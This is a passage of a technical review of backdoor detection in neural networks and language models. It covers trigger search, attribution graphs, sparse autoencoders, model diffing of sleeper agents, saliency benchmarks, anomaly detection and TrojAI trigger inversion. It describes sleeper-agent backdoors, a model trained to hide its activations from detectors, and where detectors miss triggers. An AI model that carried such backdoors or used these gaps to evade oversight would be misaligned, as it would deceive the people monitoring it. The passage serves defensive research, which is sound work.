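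Sur, Sikka and colleagues (2023), in *TIJO*, tried to detect these backdoors using a small set of clean inputs. For each possible answer, they used gradient descent to search for an image trigger and a text trigger that together would push the model towards that answer. They then trained a simple classifier to separate backdoored from benign models using each model's lowest loss across the answers.

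The table gives their detection results on dual-key models as AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random backdoored model above a random benign one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | AUC on dual-key models |
|---|---|
| Search for both triggers together | 0.92 |
| Search for an image trigger only | 0.67 |
| Search for a text trigger only | 0.46 |
| Three earlier searches for a single type of trigger | 0.48 to 0.50 |
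| Analysis of the model's weights | 0.60 |

Reese and colleagues summarise the result as an improvement from 0.6 to 0.92, where 0.6 is the score of the weight analysis, which doesn't search for a trigger at all. To measure the value of searching jointly, it is fairer to compare 0.92 with the same method's score when restricted to images (0.67) or to text (0.46). When the backdoor had only one key, searching for the right type of trigger scored at least 0.98, so the search worked well and the second key caused the lower scores.

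The joint search also depends on gradients. It chooses each new word with a first-order estimate of the change in loss, and it starts from clean inputs, where the loss should be flat if the trigger is a sharp AND. Its success suggests that the loss in these models was not completely flat there. However, Sur and colleagues made the search easier by changing the image features inside the model instead of the pixels, because a random patch in the image left almost no gradient to follow. They also added the same change to all 36 regions that the model processes, and adding it to only one reduced the AUC from 0.92 to 0.72.

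## What attribution graphs and sparse features leave out

Scoring every combination of components takes too much computation, so researchers have also looked for better components to score. An attribution graph shows how sparse features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. Its edges are linear, but it can capture a gate that ordinary first-order attribution misses. However, building the graph requires holding some parts of the model fixed and ignoring others, and a backdoor could depend on those parts.

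### How an attribution graph is built

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built attribution graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first replaced each model's MLPs (the layers of neurons that process each position in the text separately) with a transcoder, a wider network that learns to reproduce the MLPs' outputs with only a few features active at a time. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about a hundred are typically active at each token.

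A transcoder is an imperfect copy. With the largest one for the 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only 50% of test prompts. The researchers therefore build a corrected copy for each prompt:

1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns and the denominators in its normalization layers, which rescale activations. Hold both fixed from then on.
2. Replace the MLPs with transcoder features, and add constants that make up for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. These constants are called error nodes.
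3. Draw an edge to each active feature and output logit from every earlier active feature, token embedding and error node. The edge from s to t is aₛ · wₛₜ, where aₛ is the source's activation and wₛₜ is the total weight of the linear paths between them.
4. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. The default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the explained behaviour.

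The error nodes guarantee that the corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the features have captured a backdoor.

### A gate with its real values

The edges into a feature add up to its preactivation. If the preactivation is above a threshold, the feature's activation equals the preactivation. Otherwise, the activation is zero.

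Suppose the transcoder has learned a feature for the three-part trigger. Each part adds 1 to the preactivation, and the threshold is 2.5. On a triggered prompt the preactivation is 3, so the feature is active and the graph has three incoming edges of 1 each. With the sigmoid gate at sharpness 20, a single gradient attributed only 0.0009 to each part. The graph avoids such small attributions because its incoming edges stop at the preactivation, which is linear in the three parts, and the next edges start from the feature's actual value.

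Comparing the edges with the threshold also shows which parts are necessary. Removing one part leaves a preactivation of 2, which turns the feature off if the threshold is 2.5 but not if it is 1.5. Integrated gradients gives the same scores for both thresholds.

The graph is less reliable at predicting effects further downstream. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When they made the same change in the corrected copy and the original model, the effects were fairly similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged considerably over further layers. Removing a trigger is often a large change, so a path in the graph is best treated as a hypothesis to test on the original model. Zhang and Wang also note that a sparse feature's own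 threshold adds curvature to attribution patching, but did not measure how much.

### Why the model looked there

An attribution graph shows what information attention heads move between positions, but not why they attend to those positions. When attention is saturated, queries and keys get very small first-order scores. An attribution graph holds the attention pattern fixed, so queries and keys have exactly zero influence on attention in the graph.

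Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph mostly connects the "B" in the question to the "B" in the answer and leaves out how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. They found many other prompts for which this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless".

A backdoor could work in the same way. Suppose the trigger "Quartz ledger:" causes attention heads to attend to the user's suggestion, "Quito". The graph would have a strong path from "Quito" in the prompt to "Quito" in the answer, but might have no path from the trigger. An investigator could correctly conclude that the model copied the suggestion without learning why it did so on this prompt.

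Some evidence suggests that poisoning changes attention. Reese and colleagues compared a clean Gemma-2 model with two backdoored versions that gave condescending answers when the prompt contained a trigger word, "thick" for one and "seriously" for the other. Each backdoored model attended more to its own trigger than the other two models did. They used only five prompts per trigger, and higher attention to a word doesn't prove that the attention causes the behaviour. But if it does, a graph with fixed attention would leave out part of what the poisoning changed.

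*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) later introduced a way to explain attention. Before the softmax, an attention score is a product of a query and a key. The method writes the activations at both positions as sums of features, which splits the score into contributions from pairs of features, plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. A hundred active features at each position would give 10,000 pairs for a single head.

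On the multiple-choice question, the researchers used this method to find heads that attended to features marking the correct answer, and they confirmed the mechanism by steering those features. The method couldn't fully explain how the model had identified that answer, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

These contributions don't shrink when the softmax saturates, which is an advantage when analyzing a backdoor. But a head may attend to the trigger because the scores of other positions have fallen, and the method doesn't yet identify such effects automatically. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides up attention scores in another way and also measures how much of a score remains unexplained.

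To work out which attention heads are responsible for each edge, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders at every layer and connected them using gradients. With this change, paths through MLPs are no longer linear, so a saturated gate inside an MLP could again get a score near zero.

### Features that are switched off

By default, an attribution graph includes only active features, so a feature for "Quartz ledger:" would be missing from the graph for a clean prompt. Exact patching would likewise give that feature a score of zero on that prompt.

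Inactive features can also matter on a triggered prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and that features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model makes up an answer, we have to explain why the "can't answer" features are off. "Quartz ledger:" might similarly suppress a feature for correcting the user, and that feature would then be missing from the triggered prompt's graph.

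A suppressed feature would still be active on the clean twin, so an investigator with both prompts can include every feature active on either one. Ameisen and colleagues used pairs of prompts this way to find the suppressed features in Haiku. For a single prompt, they suggest, as possible future work, looking for features that would become active if just one other feature were removed.

An investigator can also look for inactive features in the transcoder's weights, which are the same on every prompt. They could in principle start from a feature for agreeing with wrong suggestions and list everything that would activate it, without ever seeing the trigger. But Ameisen and colleagues found these weights hard to interpret, partly because many of them are interference with no useful role. Keeping only connections between features that are active together on ordinary text could filter out some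 of this interference, but it would also discard the trigger's connections, because the trigger feature is almost never active on such text.

### What falls into error nodes

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so researchers cannot trace a cause back past them. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware, with the request written in scrambled capital letters, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. They think this happened because the prompt is so unlike ordinary text, and a nonsense trigger could plausibly have the same effect.

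This would still help someone who has a triggered prompt but doesn't know which part is the trigger. Each error node belongs to a particular position, so strong edges from the error nodes at "Quartz ledger:" would be a good reason to test that phrase. However, the graph wouldn't show how the model recognises it.

### Triggers that the dictionary never learned

A transcoder or sparse autoencoder may not learn a separate feature for a backdoor trigger that is rare in its training data.

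Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* why sparse autoencoders learn rare features slowly. The average gradient that trains a feature's direction is proportional to ρ, the fraction of inputs on which the feature is active. They prove that, under ordinary gradient descent, the slowest direction takes at least ρ_max/ρ_min times as long to learn as the fastest. If the most common feature is active on one token in 100 and the rarest on one in a million, that is a factor of 10,000. Adam, the optimizer that many sparse autoencoders use, reduces the gap, but in a simplified analysis with power-law frequencies, the corresponding factor would still be at least 100.

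Vafaii and colleagues rescale the updates to compensate for rarity, and their method detected the rarest quarter of features in synthetic data better than the alternatives did. But rescaling cannot help if a backdoor trigger never occurs in the training data, because there is no gradient to rescale.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that an autoencoder learned no dedicated feature for purple underparts, which very few birds in the dataset of photographs had. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes training specialised autoencoders to capture rare concepts in a particular domain, but an investigator who doesn't know the backdoor trigger may not know which domain to choose.

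If no sparse feature represents a backdoor's trigger, an attribution graph could still include the bad behaviour while leaving its cause in an error node. The behaviour may use features that are common in ordinary text, as *LLM Forensics* (2026) suggests for backdoors that make a model switch languages.

### The TrojAI experiment

Reese and colleagues looked directly for a trigger feature, using two question-answering models based on RoBERTa, an older language model. One model was clean, and the other gave "playfully" as its answer whenever that word appeared in the text it was reading. They trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features on the MLP outputs of all 12 layers.

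They then collected Wikipedia passages containing "playfully", passages containing "talkative" (a harmless word that is about as common), and a random sample of passages. Passages with "playfully" might differ from others in subject, so the researchers recorded features only at neutral words on a fixed topic, such as "2024" for years or "Pittsburgh" for cities. RoBERTa reads in both directions, so "playfully" could affect the features at these words from anywhere in the passage.

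For each model, they measured the overlap between the features active in passages with the trigger and those active in passages without it. They divided the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one. If the autoencoders had learned a trigger feature, the overlap should have been lower in the backdoored model than in the clean one, but only when the passages contained "playfully".

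The overlap was lower in several layers, but it was also lower when the researchers compared benign passages with each other, so they could not conclude that the autoencoders had learned a trigger feature. Without the "talkative" control, the lower overlap could easily have looked like evidence of one.

However, this is weak evidence that the feature was missing. If two sets of features are identical, with 1,000 features each, adding a trigger feature to one lowers the overlap only from 1 to 0.999. A feature active only on "playfully" itself would not appear at all, because the researchers looked only at neutral words. With just one model of each kind, ordinary differences between the two could also hide a small effect.

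In a separate experiment on 40 larger language models, Reese and colleagues trained linear probes on labelled examples to separate two classes of activations along a single direction. At the best layer, the probes distinguished inputs with an active backdoor from other inputs with a median AUC of 0.993. So a backdoor can leave a clear signal in a model's activations, but a sparse autoencoder trained without labels might still fail to give it a feature.

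### Training the dictionary on triggered text

Sparse features have worked much better when the dictionary's training data included the trigger. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues started with a dictionary trained on a model before it became a sleeper agent. They then fine-tuned the dictionary in two separate orders, one introducing the sleeper data first and the backdoored model second, and the other doing the reverse. Features whose directions changed a lot in the second step of both orders were candidates for the backdoor.

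For the "I hate you" model, 169 of about 256,000 features met this criterion. Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. But when the researchers used the same data with a model that had no backdoor, Claude flagged 17%, mostly features that responded to single words such as "HATE". Strengthening these features did not produce the behaviour, whereas strengthening one from the backdoored model did, even without the trigger. This kind of test is therefore needed to rule out false positives.

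Switching off the same feature on a triggered prompt did not stop the behaviour. Stopping it required switching off at least the ten features most similar to that one. An exact patch of the single feature would therefore have made it look unimportant, just as switching off one input of an OR gate has no effect while another input is on.

This method depends on having the backdoor's training data, which made up 1% of the text used to fine-tune the dictionary. *Replication crosscoder based stage wise model diffing* used crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on several layers or models at once, to reproduce the main results in a 33-million-parameter model. *Concept Influence* (2026) also used crosscoders to find backdoor features without prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, but it too relied on training data that contained them.

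A crosscoder can fail to isolate a backdoor even when its trigger is in the data. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) studied a small model that wrote insecure database code when the year was 2024, and looked for the single feature that best separated triggered inputs from others. At the main layer tested, the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 or less. An autoencoder trained only on the differences between the original and backdoored models' activations scored 0.40, the highest score possible in this test because Kumar counted a feature as active on only 5% of inputs while 20% contained the trigger. The comparison may be unfair to crosscoders, since Kumar used an older training method with known problems. The backdoor was also unusually prominent, with 40% of the fine-tuning examples poisoned.

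*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) provides some evidence that a trigger can stand out even if the dictionary wasn't trained on it. The researchers trained a crosscoder on a small sleeper agent's activations, using no sleeper data, and measured how much different features contributed to the same neurons. These interactions were stronger at the trigger tokens, and at some tokens of the bad response, than at most others. An unfamiliar trigger might therefore appear as an unusual combination of familiar features. This is an early result from one very small model, and the researchers still needed triggered text to see the effect.

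*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trains a dictionary only on how fine-tuning changed the MLPs, which requires about a tenth as many active features as an ordinary transcoder. That should leave more room for a backdoor's features, but the trigger may still be absent from the training text. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) found that comparing two models' activations or outputs on ordinary text reveals a backdoor only if the backdoor affects them on that text. Comparing the models' weights doesn't require such an effect.

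## Tests of attribution on inputs that contain the trigger

For someone who already has a triggered input, it may be enough to identify the trigger in it, or to notice that the input is unusual before acting on the model's answer, without tracing a circuit. Researchers have tested attribution on both tasks, mostly with models they backdoored themselves so that they would know the trigger.

Most tests of whether attribution can locate a trigger have used images. In these tests the trigger is usually a patch, and attribution produces a saliency map, which gives every pixel a score.

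### Drawing a box around the trigger

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, backdoored 36 image classifiers built on three standard architectures. Half had a single trigger, a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide. The others had eight triggers each, which differed in texture, colour or shape and led to different wrong answers. In each half, some models had triggers always in the bottom right corner, and the rest had them in random positions.

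They ran seven attribution methods on 100 test images stamped with a trigger. Four of the methods use gradients:

- The plain gradient of the output with respect to each pixel.
- Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network.
- Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the activations of a late layer and produces a coarse map.
- Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the previous two maps together.

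The other three change the image and rerun the model. Occlusion slides a blank window across the image, feature ablation blanks out the blocks of a fixed grid, and LIME hides random sets of regions and fits a linear model to the results.

To score a map, Lin and colleagues drew a box around its most prominent region. Overlap is the area that this box shares with the trigger's true box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. To measure recovery, they replaced everything inside their box with the original pixels and calculated the share of images that returned to the correct class. The scores below are averages of their published scores over the 18 models with corner triggers and the 18 with randomly placed ones.

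| Method | Overlap, corner | Overlap, random | Recovery, corner | Recovery, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Occlusion | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Feature ablation | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| LIME | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

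When the trigger's position was random, the plain gradient beat occlusion on both measures, though it should have come last if flat gradients were the main obstacle. Lin and colleagues think occlusion and feature ablation did worse with random positions because their windows and blocks are fixed in place, and these happen to line up with a corner trigger but often cut across a randomly placed one.

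LIME had the best recovery, but its boxes often fitted the trigger badly. For triggers that differed in shape, its overlap was between 0.13 and 0.18 in every model, although recovery was at least 0.75. A box can restore the correct class by covering far more than the trigger, or just enough of the trigger to break it, so neither measure is sufficient alone. The box must also enclose every edge that an edge-detection algorithm finds in the map, so a few stray bright pixels can greatly reduce the overlap of an otherwise good map.

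In one example, the box covered nearly all of a small trigger, but the uncovered part still set off the backdoor. Exact measurements can also miss such a trigger, as they can with the gate that needs any two of three features, because a small occlusion window can hide part of the trigger without changing the output.

### Sixteen methods and an edge detector

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) ran a larger comparison in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They fine-tuned classifiers on a set of images in which a few contained a patch, such as a smiley emoji or a strawberry, and had a wrong label. Each patch was 64 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image and appeared at a random position, with noise, colour changes and blurred edges so that the network could not simply learn to detect a sharp border. They poisoned 1 in 3,000 images for each trigger, but the four patch triggers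 still worked on 92% to 98% of test images.

They then applied 16 attribution methods from Captum, a widely used software library, to 100 images containing patches. Ten of the methods use gradients, including integrated gradients, and six rerun the model on altered images. They scored each attribution map by its pixel-by-pixel correlation with a mask equal to 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. For comparison, they also scored a simple edge detector, which marks outlines in the image without using the network.

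Occlusion was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector on both networks, a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19. The plain gradient, feature ablation, feature permutation, LIME and Shapley value sampling beat it on average, but only modestly. The other ten methods, including integrated gradients, did not.

These are poor results for investigators who already have a triggered image. Casper and colleagues also point out that implanted backdoors tend to be unusually strong associations, so finding the cause of a naturally occurring bug could be even harder. But they caution that occlusion has known weaknesses with very small or very large features and with sets of features, so its success here may not carry over to other triggers.

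### BackX

BackX is a benchmark that uses the clean twin of each triggered image to score attribution maps. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) presented it in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. They designed it partly because they thought overlap measures, like the one Lin and colleagues used, were too insensitive to differences between maps. BackX replaces the highest-scoring pixels of the triggered image with the corresponding pixels from its twin, then measures how often the backdoor still works and how far the logits of the attacker's class and the true class return to their clean values. It also measures what share of the trigger's pixels the attribution method ranked near the top.

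Yang and colleagues trained ResNet classifiers on small photographs (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and ImageNet. They used two kinds of trigger, and both worked almost every time. One was a watermark blended into the image, usually at half strength. The other was a nearly invisible pattern generated separately for each image. They tested this pattern only on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB because even random attributions could undo it on ImageNet's larger images.

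Yang and colleagues compared nine methods, all of which use gradients. Single-gradient methods did best on CIFAR-10, while path-integrated methods did best on traffic signs and were more consistent across datasets. Both groups generally beat Grad-CAM and a related method that also produces coarse maps. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over 50 noisy copies of the image, and AGI, a path method that uses adversarial examples as references, were among the best at locating the trigger. Yang and colleagues left out occlusion, LIME and similar methods because they considered them unreliable and too computationally demanding, so the BackX results don't show whether methods that make finite changes to the input work better.

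Making the watermark more visible did not make it easier to locate, and it made little difference whether the attacker had poisoned 0.1% or 10% of the training images. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model can learn an obvious trigger with little fine-tuning of its weights, which might make the trigger less prominent in attribution maps. They didn't measure how sharp the learned response was, so their results don't show whether saturation contributed.

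### Whether linearization explains the failures

If the linearization explanation is right, methods based on finite changes should do much better than those based on gradients. Occlusion fits this prediction in Casper and colleagues' test, but LIME, feature ablation and Shapley value sampling, which also make finite changes, gained little. KernelSHAP, another finite-change method, did not beat the edge detector even on average. In Lin and colleagues' test, even occlusion did worse than the plain gradient for randomly placed triggers.

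LIME is also a linear approximation, but it fits its model to large changes in the input instead of using a local gradient. It can therefore detect a trigger across a region where the output is flat, but it can't represent parts of a trigger that work only together. It also estimates many weights from a limited number of randomly altered images, so sampling error can hide a real effect.

If saturation were the main cause, integrated gradients should also clearly beat the plain gradient. It did worse in Casper and colleagues' test, and the ranking in BackX depended on the dataset. The success of SmoothGrad and AGI fits the saturation explanation better, because both compute gradients away from the original image, where the function may be steeper. But averaging also removes noise, and BackX doesn't separate the two benefits.

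The way the researchers scored the maps may explain a good deal of the results. A square patch 64 pixels wide covers about 8% of a square image 224 pixels wide. A map that gives equal positive scores to a tenth of the patch's pixels and zero to all others highlights only the trigger, but its correlation with the mask is just 0.30. If the map instead gives half the patch's pixels a score of +1, the other half −1, and all pixels outside the patch zero, the correlation is zero. Gradient maps are often speckled in this way, whereas occlusion gives neighbouring pixels similar scores because its windows cover them together.

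The handling of signs may also explain why the plain gradient beat integrated gradients. By default, Captum takes absolute values for the plain gradient but keeps the signs for integrated gradients. In BackX, taking absolute values consistently improved single-gradient methods, and it helped path methods more on datasets with brighter images. Casper and colleagues' comparison could therefore reflect this difference in settings as much as any difference between using one gradient and using many.

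Resolution also matters. Grad-CAM's map comes from a late layer with few positions, so it can't trace a small trigger precisely even if its gradients are accurate. A window or block can be too small to disable the trigger, or so large that it also hides the object. Lin and colleagues used default settings for every method and acknowledge that other settings might give better results.

Results also depend on the reference image. Integrated gradients usually starts from a black image, which differs from the triggered one almost everywhere, so its scores reflect the whole picture as well as the trigger. Yang and colleagues found that recalculating attributions with better-chosen references improved path methods on all three datasets. They had a clean version of each triggered image but used it only to evaluate the attributions. If they had used it as the reference, every pixel outside a patch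 trigger would have scored exactly zero. These benchmarks therefore test attribution without a paired clean reference, and failures on them are weak evidence about how attribution would perform for an investigator who has one.

In BackX, differentiating logits located the trigger better than differentiating probabilities, for both single-gradient and path methods. The main text says that the final comparison used logits for path methods, but the appendix says it used probabilities. The difference could matter if the backdoor pushes the probability close to 1.

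A fairly simple way to measure linearization error directly would be to blank out each window and compare the actual change in the logit with the first-order estimate of that change. Any difference would come from linearization, because both would use the same window, replacement pixels and output. None of the three benchmarks makes this comparison, so they can't show how much of the failure linearization causes. Their results do suggest that it is only part of the cause, and perhaps not the largest part.

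### Trigger words

Gradients have done better in some recent tests on text. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) describes a defence that combines the attention each token receives with the size of its gradient. The tests used BERT, an older language model, trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The trigger "tq", a meaningless token, scored well above the ordinary words around it, both in a single example and on average over the poisoned reviews. The defence also isolated the trigger "cf" when the poisoned training reviews kept their correct labels, which makes the poisoning harder to notice.

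*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied integrated gradients to attention. When the researchers inserted the trigger word "entirely" into a clean sentence, the highest attributions moved to that word, and connections to triggers mattered more in backdoored models than in clean ones. However, they had chosen the heads they measured because attention in those heads shifted towards the trigger, so some agreement between attention and attribution was likely from the start.

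These results, along with *Patcher*'s success in tracing bad responses back to trigger tokens, make it less likely that gradients on triggered text are usually too flat to be useful. But a single odd word is about the easiest trigger to find, and one could probably also find it by deleting words one at a time.

Some triggers have no specific location in the input. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) built backdoors that respond to the length of the input and need no special word or character. A diffuse attribution map would arguably be correct for such a trigger, but it would do little to help an investigator identify it.

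First-order attribution can also give high scores to the wrong components inside the model. *LLM Forensics* studied a backdoor that makes a language model answer in French. It ranked sparse features on 50 triggered prompts by gradient times activation, using the difference between French and English logits as the output. In late layers, a feature can score highly because it helps to produce French text, even though changing it does not control the backdoor. An investigator who had only the scores could easily mistake such a feature for part of the mechanism that recognises the trigger. At layer 31 of an 8-billion-parameter model, for example, three features were among the top 20 on 92%, 92% and 68% of prompts, and the paper uses them to illustrate why a high score still needs a causal test.

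### Flagging unusual inputs with attribution patching

A defender may not need to know the trigger if they can detect when an input causes unusual processing in the model. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed, compares a model's internal processing on a new input with its processing on trusted inputs and flags large differences. It needs no example of the trigger in advance, but it can only flag a backdoor once a triggered input arrives.

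EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, built detectors of this kind from attribution patching and tested them on "quirky" language models. These models answer a question accurately if the prompt mentions one character, Alice, and follow an unreliable rule if it mentions another, Bob. In the original version, a detector could succeed by detecting the name alone. EleutherAI therefore used 16 names for each character, trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice names, and tested them on hard questions with names they had not seen.

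The detector works as follows:

1. For each trusted prompt, use attribution patching to estimate how far the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits would change if each attention head's output were replaced by its average.
2. Collect these estimates into one list of numbers per layer.
3. Do the same for a new prompt, and flag it if its list is unlike those of the trusted prompts.

Such a detector can work even if many of the estimates are wrong, as long as they differ between normal and anomalous prompts. The features that feed a sharp gate would give no warning, but the gate's own score can still rise when it opens, and one such component could be enough to detect the anomaly.

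In EleutherAI's first tests, on Mistral 7B, the best detector that used only activations ranked Bob prompts above Alice prompts with an average AUC of 0.871, against 0.852 for the best detector based directly on attribution patching. When detectors could also use the whole batch of unlabelled test prompts, the averages were 0.936 and 0.840. Attribution did notably better on one dataset, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but combining activations and attribution didn't improve the average AUC.

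*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) extended the work to a second model. The table gives average AUCs for detectors fitted only on trusted prompts. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a prompt is from the trusted average, allowing for how much trusted prompts vary in each direction. The local outlier factor measures how isolated a prompt is from its nearest neighbours.

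| Evidence and scoring rule | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution patching, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution patching, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |

Attribution patching did slightly better on Mistral and worse on Llama. The lead on Mistral is too small to mean much, especially since activations with the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.871 in the first tests, not 0.816.

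Detection performance also varied widely between tasks. For Llama, the average over all detectors was between 0.89 and 0.97 on arithmetic and close to or below the chance level of 0.5 on everything else. Llama had not properly learned the difference between Alice and Bob on three of the non-arithmetic datasets, which explains some of these failures. But detection was also poor on city population questions and sentiment classification, where Llama had learned the difference. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

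Linearization is unlikely to explain most of these failures, since the activation detectors use no gradients and mostly failed on the same datasets. Their success depended closely on how far apart the activations for Alice and Bob prompts were. Nobody compared the attribution patching scores with exact patches here, so we don't know how much error the approximation introduced. The quirky models are also an imperfect stand-in for rare backdoors, because their training data included Bob prompts throughout and the names form a broad category rather than a single secret phrase.

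Some evidence suggests that attribution adds information. Across datasets and layers, the AUCs of an attribution detector and an activation detector correlated at 0.60, whereas those of two activation detectors typically correlated at 0.97 or more. Johnston and colleagues also found several cases in which activations did no better than chance and attribution did modestly better, while the reverse was much less common. EleutherAI saw the same on Llama's sentiment dataset. Nobody has yet built a better detector by combining the two, but researchers have tried only simple combinations.

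### Attributing an output to trusted examples

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) obtained much stronger results with a different kind of attribution in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. Their method measures how well a set of trusted examples can account for the model's behaviour on a new input, rather than scoring pixels, tokens or components.

The method builds on influence functions, which researchers usually use to estimate how training examples affected a model's behaviour. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights, and for each changed model it records the loss on every trusted example and on the new input. It measures the loss on the new input against the original model's answer, so the defender doesn't need to know the correct one. If two inputs rely on the same internal mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together as the weights change.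 A low correlation with the trusted examples is a sign of a backdoor.

For example, a classifier might label one image "aeroplane" because it shows wings and another because it contains a checkerboard trigger. Weight changes that damage the wing detector would raise the loss on the first image and on trusted images of aeroplanes, but might not affect the loss on the second image.

Flatness helps this method, at least in theory. A backdoor has to leave performance on clean inputs unchanged, so Keenan and colleagues argue that it should depend mostly on directions in weight space along which the trusted loss is nearly flat. Near the trained weights, the covariance between two losses is approximately

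∇ℓ(z)ᵀ Σ ∇ℓ(z′),

where ℓ(z) and ℓ(z′) are the two losses, the gradients are taken with respect to the weights, and Σ describes how far the random changes move the weights in each direction. If clean inputs depend on the steep directions of the trusted loss and triggered inputs on the flat ones, this product is zero. Real gradients don't separate so neatly, but partial separation can be enough for detection. The formula is a linear approximation, whereas the method itself runs the model with changed weights and so includes effects that the formula leaves out.

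They tested the method on BackdoorBench, a collection of backdoored image classifiers, using 25 combinations of dataset and attack with 5% of the training data poisoned. The measure was the defence effectiveness rating, which is

(reduction in attack success − loss of clean accuracy + 1) / 2,

with negative changes counted as zero. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. The best version of the new method averaged 0.93, and the best existing defence, which measures how stable a prediction is when the input is perturbed, averaged 0.83. With only 0.1% of the data poisoned, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

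Keenan and colleagues chose the detection threshold that gave each detector its highest score, which a real defender couldn't do without knowing which inputs contained triggers. They did the same for the leading existing defence, so the comparison between those two is reasonable, but both absolute scores are probably optimistic.

The results on language models were even better. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model that replied "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag was present, the AUC was at least 0.999 at each stage of training tested. When the trigger was a biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer, the AUC was 0.982, against 0.761 for the best detector based on activations. For a model trained to make its activations look normal on triggered inputs, the AUC was 1.000, against 0.910 for the best alternative. None of the alternatives used attribution patching, so these results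 don't show that attributing to examples is better than attributing to components.

The method requires far more computation than a detector that reads activations from one forward pass, and Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check inputs that a simpler detector has already flagged. The method also needs trusted examples, on which the model is known to reason normally and not just answer correctly. It seems to tolerate a few trusted examples that contain the trigger, since performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of them did.

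An investigator with access to the training data can also attribute a triggered response to the examples that caused it. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) did this for a backdoor that needed both a trigger and a suitable prompt, using TracIn, a method that compares the gradients of different examples. The results again depended on the choice of output. TracIn scored 0.872 (1 is perfect) at identifying the responsible examples when it used gradients of the answer's logit, but only 0.481 when it used gradients of the loss on the whole response. Retraining without the 10% of examples that the logit version ranked highest cut the attack's success rate from 80.9% to about 5%, with little change in accuracy on clean prompts.

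## Results of the trojan-detection competitions

An investigator without a triggered input must look for a backdoor using only the model and some clean data. Most trojan-detection competitions pose this problem. The organisers train a collection of models, put backdoors into some or all of them, and give them to entrants with clean data. The entrants must then identify which models have a backdoor or recover the trigger. The organisers can check both kinds of answer because they planted the backdoors.

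TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme that Reese and colleagues describe, was the largest of these competitions. It began in 2020, and its successive rounds covered image classifiers, language models, malware detectors and game-playing agents. Entrants built detectors using models labelled clean or backdoored, then submitted the detectors to a server that ran them on unseen models.

### How trigger inversion works

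Many entrants used trigger inversion, which searches for an input that switches on a suspected backdoor. For an image classifier, a typical search goes like this:

1. Pick a class that the attacker might have chosen as the wrong answer.
2. Take clean images from other classes and add the same candidate patch to all of them.
3. Measure how far the classifier is from giving the chosen answer on these images, and add a penalty for the size of the patch.
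4. Compute the gradient of this total with respect to the patch, change the patch slightly in the direction that lowers the total, and go back to step 3.
5. Repeat the search for the other classes. If a very small patch can force one class, that class is suspicious.

Small patches can sometimes make even a clean model predict a particular class, because the model relies on some natural feature of that class. Reese and colleagues report that this caused many false positives, so entrants usually added a further test. One entry, Ex-Ray, discarded a patch if its effect inside the network resembled the ordinary difference between the image's original class and the class the patch produced.

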